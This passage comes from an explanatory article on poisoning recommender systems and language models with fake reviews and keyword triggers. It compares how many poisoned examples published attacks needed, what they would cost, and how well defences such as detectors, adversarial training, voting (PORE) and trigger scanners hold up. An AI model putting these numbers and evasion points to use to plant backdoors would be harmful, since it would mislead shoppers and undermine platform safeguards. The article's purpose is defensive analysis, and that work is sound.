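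The same problem arises when the trigger is a popular product, as in AlignPoison. Suppose 2% of a shop's 100,000 purchase histories contain that product. If an attacker adds 1,000 histories in which the target comes right after it, the fakes make up a third of all histories containing the popular product. In a shop with ten million histories and the same 2% share, they would make up only about 0.5%. Although the target only has to be recommended after the trigger, the model also learns what usually comes next from genuine customers who bought the trigger product.

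Percentages from small datasets are therefore hard to apply to large shops. The smallest RAGAN attack by Yang and colleagues on the musical instruments data used about seven accounts, or 0.5% of users, and about 50 reviews in total. In a shop with 100 million customers, 0.5% would be 500,000 accounts, and the more usual 1% would be a million. The smallest IndirectAD test used 0.05%, which would still be 50,000 accounts.

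A real attacker might need far fewer than that, because most of those customers will never look for a guitar stand. But seven is probably too low. The dataset had only 900 products, averaging 11 reviews each, so the target had few rivals and none of them had much data. Adding accounts also brought diminishing returns. About seven accounts reached 33% of users, and six times as many reached 56%.

### The numbers side by side

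The table gives the number and share of poisoned examples in the main experiments. When a study tested several settings, the table doesn't always show the most successful one. IndirectAD, for example, worked better on Amazon Books than on MovieLens-1M.

| Attack | Unit | Count | Share | Dataset | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl, promotion | Accounts | 100 | 1.3% | 7,463 users | Of 22 target films, the number in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5 |
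| Fang and colleagues, promotion | Accounts | About 51 | 1% | 5,073 users | HR@10 rose from 0.01% to 5.76% |
| Huang and colleagues, promotion | Accounts | About 302 | 5% | 6,040 users | HR@10 rose from 0% to 0.60% |
| Wang and colleagues, promotion with a bridge item | Accounts | About 6 | 0.1% | About 6,000 users | No clear gain on MovieLens-1M |
| Yang and colleagues, promotion with reviews | Accounts | About 7 | 0.5% | 1,429 users | HR@10 rose from 0% to 33.2% |
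| Agent4SR, promotion with reviews | Accounts | About 170 | 5% | About 3,500 users | HR@10 of 1.12% |
| Chiang and colleagues, serving-time review | Reviews | 1 per product | – | – | Predicted rating rose by 0.36 stars |
| AlignPoison, product as trigger | Histories | – | 1% | – | Target in the top ten 43 percentage points more often |
| Wallace and colleagues, phrase as trigger | Sentences | 50 | 0.07% | About 67,000 examples | 100% success |
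| Wan and colleagues, phrase as trigger | Examples | 100 | 2% | About 5,000 examples | 92.8% success |
| Sivapiromrat and colleagues, phrase as trigger | Examples | 150 | 3% | About 5,000 examples | 89% to 99% success |
| Clarke and colleagues, user's name as trigger | Examples | About 500 | 0.5% | About 100,000 examples | Model learned to answer in German |
| Li, Li and colleagues, "fast food" as trigger | Question-answer pairs | 200 | 16.7% | 1,200 pairs | 94% to almost 100% success |
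| BadRec, title trigger in LLaRA | Examples | – | 1% | – | 96% to 100% success |
| BadRec, title trigger in TALLRec | Examples | 1 | 6.25% | 16 examples | Worked with every type of trigger tested |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Documents | 250 | 0.00016% | 260 billion tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, German answers | Examples | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Over 80% success |

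Among the attacks that used words or phrases as triggers, the known numbers of poisoned examples range from 1 to about 500, while their shares of the training data differ by a factor of about 100,000. This fits the idea that the number matters more than the share for triggers, but it is weak evidence on its own because researchers often chose the numbers for convenience and few looked for the minimum. The strongest evidence still comes from experiments that varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

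The promotion results show no such pattern. Seven accounts reached a third of the users in one dataset, while 302 reached fewer than 1% in another. The recommender, the target and the competition all differed, so the number of accounts alone doesn't predict the outcome.

BadRec is the most relevant trigger experiment because it attacked recommenders. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* doesn't give the number of poisoned examples for LLaRA, but its results allow a rough estimate. On Last.fm, the percentages fit a test set of 122 cases (99.18%, for example, is 121 out of 122), and on the games platform Steam they fit a test set of nearly 1,200. If the training sets were eight times as large, which is a common split, the 1% would be about ten poisoned examples on Last.fm and just under 100 on Steam.

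If so, LLaRA learned the trigger from very little data. Clean examples also don't contradict what the model learns about an unusual word in a title, so the number of poisoned examples needed might stay low in a larger shop. But the researchers poisoned 1% of the data in all three datasets and didn't test a fixed number of poisoned examples against growing amounts of clean data. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether a shop with ten million training examples would need about a hundred poisoned ones or 100,000.

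### From 250 documents to 250 reviews

The experiment with 250 documents doesn't show that 250 fake reviews would be enough to plant a keyword trigger in a shop's recommender.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which would be about 1,260 words of ordinary English, or nearly eleven Amazon reviews of average length. By length, 250 documents therefore equal about 2,700 reviews. Length may not be the right measure, but the documents also provided far more training because the model had to predict hundreds of random tokens after each trigger, whereas a review with a star rating supplies a single answer.

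On the other hand, a star rating may be easier to learn. Wallace and colleagues needed only 50 examples to make a classifier call negative sentences positive, and fewer than 100 were enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a behaviour can be, since any nonsense will do. A recommender, by contrast, has to rank the product marked by the keyword above its rivals and still rank everything else sensibly.

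The trigger was also in an ideal position, at the very end of the test passage, immediately before the gibberish it was meant to produce. A keyword in a review might be followed by thousands of words about the same kettle and nine others before the recommender selects a product.

Finally, the models were general language models with at least 600 million parameters, not recommenders, and 250 documents may have been enough partly because these models can learn from few examples. DeepCoNN is a much smaller network, and the product's genuine ratings provide contrary evidence even when the keyword is rare.

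The fine-tuning results are a better guide for a shop that adapts a language model to its own reviews. If the keyword is rare and each training example pairs one review with its own rating, an attack would plausibly need between 50 and a few hundred poisoned examples. This estimate is an extrapolation from models that did other tasks, and it includes only the reviews that enter the training data, not all the reviews the attacker posts.

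An attacker may have to post many more fakes than end up in the training data. In the earlier example of a shop that used four of each product's 200 reviews, about one fake in fifty reached the model. At that rate, and at $19.37 per fake, an attacker would have to post 2,500 fakes (about $48,000) to get 50 into the training data, and 12,500 (about $242,000) to get 250 in. If the shop used every review, 250 fakes would cost less than $5,000.

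## What can a platform do about it?

The cost of an attack won't by itself protect a shop that trains its recommender on every review. The shop can try to remove fake reviews before training, train in a way that limits the effect of those that remain, or check the finished recommender and the text it receives. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed more than 40 defences, but these were for recommenders based on collaborative filtering. Most of the evidence on keyword triggers comes from research on language models.

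### Checking accounts and purchases

A shop can accept reviews only from customers who bought the product. This rule would not have kept out the reviews that Amazon sellers bought on Facebook, because the hired reviewers had made real purchases. It does make fake reviews more expensive. That seriously hinders a promotion attack that needs thousands of accounts, but it hinders planting a keyword trigger much less, because a trigger needs only 100 reviews.

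Checking an account's age or history has a similar weakness. Chiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy existing accounts from ordinary users.

Looking at accounts together can reveal more than checking each one separately. Suppose two obscure products each have 40 buyers in a shop with 100,000 customers. If the purchases were unrelated, the expected number of shared buyers would be 40 × 40 / 100,000 = 0.016. Ten shared buyers would therefore look suspicious, although related products, such as a guitar stand and a set of guitar strings, could easily share ten honest buyers.

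Attackers can also avoid leaving such patterns. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that many detectors assume fake and genuine ratings have different statistical patterns, and that fake users can adapt their ratings to remove the difference. RAGAN, for example, models each fake account on a genuine customer, so two of its accounts may have little in common except the product they target. Accounts that plant a keyword don't even need to share a product. A shop could search for shared phrases, but a phrase like "wild camping" would also connect thousands of honest campers.

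Detectors achieved F1 scores of up to 0.93 against AgentSA, but they could be less reliable in a shop with fewer fake accounts. An F1 score of 0.9 could mean that, among 100,000 genuine accounts and 1,000 fake ones, a detector finds 900 of the fakes and wrongly flags 100 customers. In a shop with 100,000 genuine accounts but only 100 fake ones, the same detector would find 90 fakes and still flag 100 customers, so most of the accounts it flagged would be genuine. If the shop deleted the flagged accounts' reviews, it would lose some of the honest ratings that count against a bad product.

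### Detecting machine-written reviews

False positives are a bigger problem for detectors that judge text. The GPT-2 detector that Chiang and colleagues used in 2023 classified only 68.6% of genuine reviews as human-written. If a shop had two million reviews and 1% of them were generated, the detector would correctly flag about 16,600 reviews and wrongly flag about 622,000, based on the error rates measured for reviews aimed at DeepCoNN. Fewer than 3% of the flagged reviews would be fake.

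The researchers also gave ChatGPT a generated review of ukulele strings and a customer's one-line joke about a product, and asked which one a person had written. ChatGPT chose the generated review because it was detailed and described personal experience. Both results are dated, since neither the detector nor that version of ChatGPT is current.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not be enough to identify fake reviews. An honest customer may use a language model to translate or tidy up a review, and a hired reviewer may write without one. An attacker can also plant a keyword trigger by hand, since it requires only the keyword and a false star rating.

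### Training on fake reviews

A shop can also generate attack reviews itself and train its recommender to ignore them, which is called adversarial training. Chiang and colleagues used their generator to write an attack review for each product in the training data, added it to the product's other reviews, and trained the recommender to predict customers' real ratings. The recommender could no longer reduce its error by relying on words such as "perfect" and "love", because those words now also appeared in reviews of products that customers disliked.

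These are the results for musical instruments, with training on the most realistic attack reviews:

| Recommender | Prediction shift before | Prediction shift after | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | 0.363 | 0.005 | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| NRCMA | 0.084 | 0.001 | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| RMG | 0.091 | 0.030 | 0.860 | 0.858 |

The protection did not reduce accuracy, but its strength depended on which attack reviews the shop used for training. After training on the realistic reviews, DeepCoNN still raised its predictions by 0.179 stars for a string of praise words, down from 0.670. Training on strings of praise words worked better, reducing the effect of every kind of generated review to less than 0.004 stars. It therefore makes sense for a shop to train on crude attack reviews as well as convincing ones.

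Chiang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the generator against the hardened recommender. A real attacker would try this, and the generator might find other words that work. The shop could then harden the recommender again, but it would be responding to each new attack after it happened.

The method targets fake text that reaches the recommender when it makes a prediction. It is less suited to a keyword backdoor, which relies on false star ratings in the training data, because it assumes those ratings are honest. The shop also has to know which word to include in its practice reviews. The generator found "perfect" and "love" because they already influenced the recommender, but it can't find a trigger this way before the recommender has learned it.

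### Stopping early and inspecting the data

Language models tend to learn a trigger more slowly than the main task. When Wallace and colleagues trained a classifier on poisoned film reviews, its accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success rate of the "James Bond" trigger kept rising. Stopping training early therefore weakens the trigger but also lowers accuracy somewhat. The trigger that Wan and colleagues planted was also much weaker after two passes through the data than after ten.

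It is hard for a shop to tell when to stop training, because it can't measure the success of a trigger it doesn't know about. If the shop keeps updating the same model on its stored reviews, each update trains the model on the fakes again. And if training stops before the recommender has learned rare patterns, it may miss genuine ones, such as a small group of customers liking a new product.

Wan and colleagues also tried smaller models and lower learning rates. Like early stopping, these gave moderate protection and reduced accuracy.

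A platform can also look for suspicious examples and remove them. Wan and colleagues flagged examples with a high loss. The loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. For a five-star review, it is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to a positive verdict. In the earlier word-weight example, the first complaint with five stars had P = 12% and a loss of 2.1. An ordinary favourable review with P = 88% would have a loss of 0.13.

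This makes the attack harder, because the poisoned examples that change the model most are also the ones it gets most wrong. But the shop has to check early, before the model learns the trigger and the loss falls. After six fake reviews, P for the same complaint was 54% and its loss had fallen to 0.6. The filter also removes honest reviews with unusual ratings, such as those from customers who confused one star with five. It does little against ordinary promotion, because glowing text normally comes with five stars.

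Inspecting reviews by hand avoids some of these mistakes but takes a lot of work. Wallace and colleagues tested two ways of deciding which examples to read first, using the poisoned sentences that didn't contain the trigger phrase. There were 50 of these in a set of 6,970:

| Order of inspection | Examples inspected | Poisoned examples found |
|---|---|---|
| Least predictable text first | 622 (9%) | 18 of 50 |
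| Closest to misclassified texts with the trigger | 1,555 (22%) | 42 of 50 |

Inspecting the same number at random would have found about four and eleven. Sorting by predictability worked poorly because many honest film critics also write unusual sentences. It would probably work worse on fluent reviews that contain the keyword openly. The other method requires the shop to already know the trigger.

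For a shop with two million reviews, 9% would be about 178,000. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take nearly 1,500 hours and, at the same success rate, would find about a third of the fakes.

### A guarantee against any fake ratings

Adversarial training and filters work against attacks that somebody has thought of. Jia and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever ratings the fake accounts gave. Their method, PORE, can use almost any existing recommender:

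1. Choose a small random subset of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times with different random subsets.
3. Have each recommender vote for one or more products for every user in its subset.
4. Show each user the products with the most votes.

A fake account can influence only the recommenders whose subsets include it. If the shop has n genuine customers, e fake accounts and subsets of s users, the share of a customer's recommenders that contain no fakes is

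clean share = C(n − 1, s − 1) / C(n + e − 1, s − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b users from a.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and uses subsets of 20, and each recommender gets one vote. For one customer, 40% of the votes go to a kettle, 30% to a toaster, 18% to a lamp and 12% to a towel. The shop shows her the top two, the kettle and the toaster.

Now suppose five fake accounts join. The formula gives a clean share of 91%, so the attacker controls at most 9% of the votes. The clean recommenders vote as before, which leaves the toaster with at least 27% of all votes. The lamp has 16% from clean recommenders and would reach only 25% if the attacker gave it all 9%, so it can't overtake the toaster and both original recommendations stay in place.

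With more fake accounts, the guarantee weakens:

| Fake accounts | Votes the attacker may control | Original recommendations guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 2 of 2 |
| 10 | 17% | 1 of 2 |
| 20 | 32% | 1 of 2 |
| 25 | 38% | 0 of 2 |

Ten fake accounts can lift the lamp above the toaster. To remove the kettle as well, the attacker has to lift two products above it and split the votes between them, which takes more than 20 accounts. The proof by Jia and colleagues uses the same reasoning for lists of any length.

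A real shop can't train on every possible subset, so PORE estimates the vote shares from a sample and allows for sampling error. Jia and colleagues trained up to 100,000 recommenders per dataset and set the error margins so that the chance of a wrong guarantee for any user was at most 0.1%. They trained only 1,000 on the much larger MovieLens-10M because each one took longer.

PORE hardly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On MovieLens-1M, 27.0% of an ordinary item-based recommender's top ten were films that users had rated in the held-back data, compared with 26.3% for the PORE version. With another type of recommender, PORE raised the figure from 32.4% to 36.3%. With smaller subsets, the guarantee holds against more fakes, but recommenders trained on very little data are less accurate.

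The guarantee covers untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. It is much less useful against promotion. If PORE guarantees eight of a customer's ten recommendations, the attacker may still control the other two and needs only one for the target item. PORE rules out promotion only for customers whose whole list it guarantees. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to limit how many customers could receive a promoted item.

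Voting might work better against triggers, although nobody appears to have tested this. If a model needs about 50 poisoned examples to learn a trigger, dividing the data among the voting models could leave each one with too few. In a shop with a million customers, 250 fake accounts and subsets of 1,000 users, about 78% of subsets would contain no fake accounts, and most of the others would contain only one. The shop would also have to limit the number of reviews per account, because otherwise a single fake account could post all 50 examples.

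But training thousands of large language models would be far too expensive, and models trained on 1,000 customers might not be useful. Voting also can't stop serving-time manipulation if every recommender receives the same new review.

### Scanning text for triggers

A shop that suspects its model already contains a backdoor can try to remove the trigger from the model's input. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* introduces P-Scanner, a language model that removes products with suspicious titles from the list of candidates. P-Scanner can do this in advance, so it hardly slows down the recommender.

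Because the shop doesn't know the trigger, P-Scanner learns from artificial ones. The training starts with genuine film titles from Netflix and adds random characters, words or short phrases. A second language model rewrites these additions to sound more natural. The two models train in turns, with the scanner learning to tell altered titles from genuine ones and the second model learning to write more triggers that the scanner misses.

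Ning, Fan and Li tested the scanner on recommenders for music, films and games, with a character code, the word "Ethereal" and a short poetic sentence as triggers. The table shows the attack success rate for LLaRA across the three datasets:

| Trigger | No scanner | With scanner, trigger at end of title | With scanner, trigger at random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character code | 96% to 100% | 0% | 0% to 0.1% |
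| Sentence | 98% to 100% | 4% to 9% | 0% |
| Single word | 98% to 100% | 25% to 52% | 15% to 30% |

The study doesn't report detection rates directly, but the trigger nearly always worked when the scanner missed it, so a success rate of 52% means the scanner missed the word about half the time. Overall, the scanner seems to have caught single-word triggers 50% to 85% of the time.

The number of false positives also has to be estimated. If the scanner removes the item that a user chose, the recommender can't pick it. On Steam, the largest test set, when no title contained a trigger, the recommender's first choice was right less often with the scanner than without it, a relative drop of 5% to 8%. This suggests that the scanner removed at least that share of genuine titles. At a rate of 5%, a shop with a million honest products would have 50,000 of them wrongly removed.

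An ordinary language model without the special training did much worse. On Steam, it flagged so many genuine titles that the share of correct first choices fell from 46.5% to 10.7%. Rewriting every title to destroy possible triggers didn't solve the problem either, as the single-word trigger still worked in 43% to 86% of cases.

P-Scanner would probably miss an ordinary word in a fluent review. It searches for text that doesn't fit, yet it often missed "Ethereal" at the end of a film title, where the word is out of place. "Great for wild camping" would probably be harder to detect because it fits naturally in a stove review. Reviews are also much longer than titles, which gives the scanner more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 5% of eight-word passages, and its errors were independent, it would flag more than half of genuine reviews of average length. Product titles could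 cause problems too, because they are full of model numbers and voltages that look like character codes.

### What monitoring can and can't reveal

A platform can count how many customers it recommends each product to and investigate sudden rises. A jump like the one in the Amazon Instant Video experiment, from practically no users to about 292, is easy to measure. But a product that appears on television may rise just as fast, so someone has to look at the ratings behind the change. The few extra recommendations that IndirectAD achieved would be hard to notice.

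A dormant trigger causes no such rise, and the "James Bond" experiments found that it hardly affects ordinary accuracy either.

The shop could search for triggers by adding each word in the language to a set of ordinary reviews and measuring how the predictions change. With 50,000 words and 100 reviews, this takes five million predictions, which is feasible for a small model. But there are 2.5 billion two-word phrases, so the search would have to skip those that few accounts have used, and it would then miss triggers planted by reviews that don't contain the phrase. It would also flag many harmless words, because "excellent" and the names of good brands should raise predictions. To tell which effects are suspicious, the shop would need a model trained on clean data, which it may not have.

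Once the attacker uses the trigger, the product rises in the rankings like any other promoted product, and monitoring can catch it. Removing that product leaves the backdoor in the model, so the attacker can use it to promote another. If the shop can identify the keyword, it can delete the reviews that contain it and retrain the model. Alternatively, it can train the model on examples that pair the keyword with correct ratings. Similar corrections greatly weakened the trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

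### Limiting the influence of one review

A shop can also make each review count for less. One common method is to calculate a product's score as if it had already received a certain number of ratings at the site's average:

score = (m × site average + sum of the product's ratings) / (m + number of ratings)

The larger m is, the less a few ratings can change the score. Suppose the site average is 4.0 and a poor kettle has ten genuine ratings that average 3.0. Its seller adds five fake five-star ratings. Meanwhile, an excellent new kettle, with ratings that average 4.8, is trying to overtake an established one that has 500 ratings with an average of 4.4:

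| m | Rise in the poor kettle's score | Ratings the excellent kettle needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 stars | 1 |
| 20 | 0.19 stars | 19 |
| 100 | 0.05 stars | 72 |

Setting m to 100 nearly eliminates the effect of the fakes, but the better kettle stays below the worse one until 72 customers have rated it. That could take a long time if the shop doesn't recommend it, and the rule might give honest sellers a reason to buy reviews.

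Review text has the same problem. Suppose DeepCoNN averaged the highest filter value from each review instead of keeping only the top one, and a typical value was 0.8. A fake review that scored 2.0 would raise the average by 0.006 for a kettle with 200 reviews, but by 0.24 for one with four. Averaging therefore protects established products much more than new ones. However, one honest report of a dangerous fault would also hardly affect the recommendation of a popular kettle.

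Limits on single reviews are less effective against keyword triggers, because 50 accounts can each post one keyword review at full weight. The shop could make its recommender ignore any word or phrase until, say, 500 different accounts have used it. At $19.37 per review, planting a new keyword would then cost at least $9,685. But the recommender would also ignore every new brand name until 500 accounts had used it.
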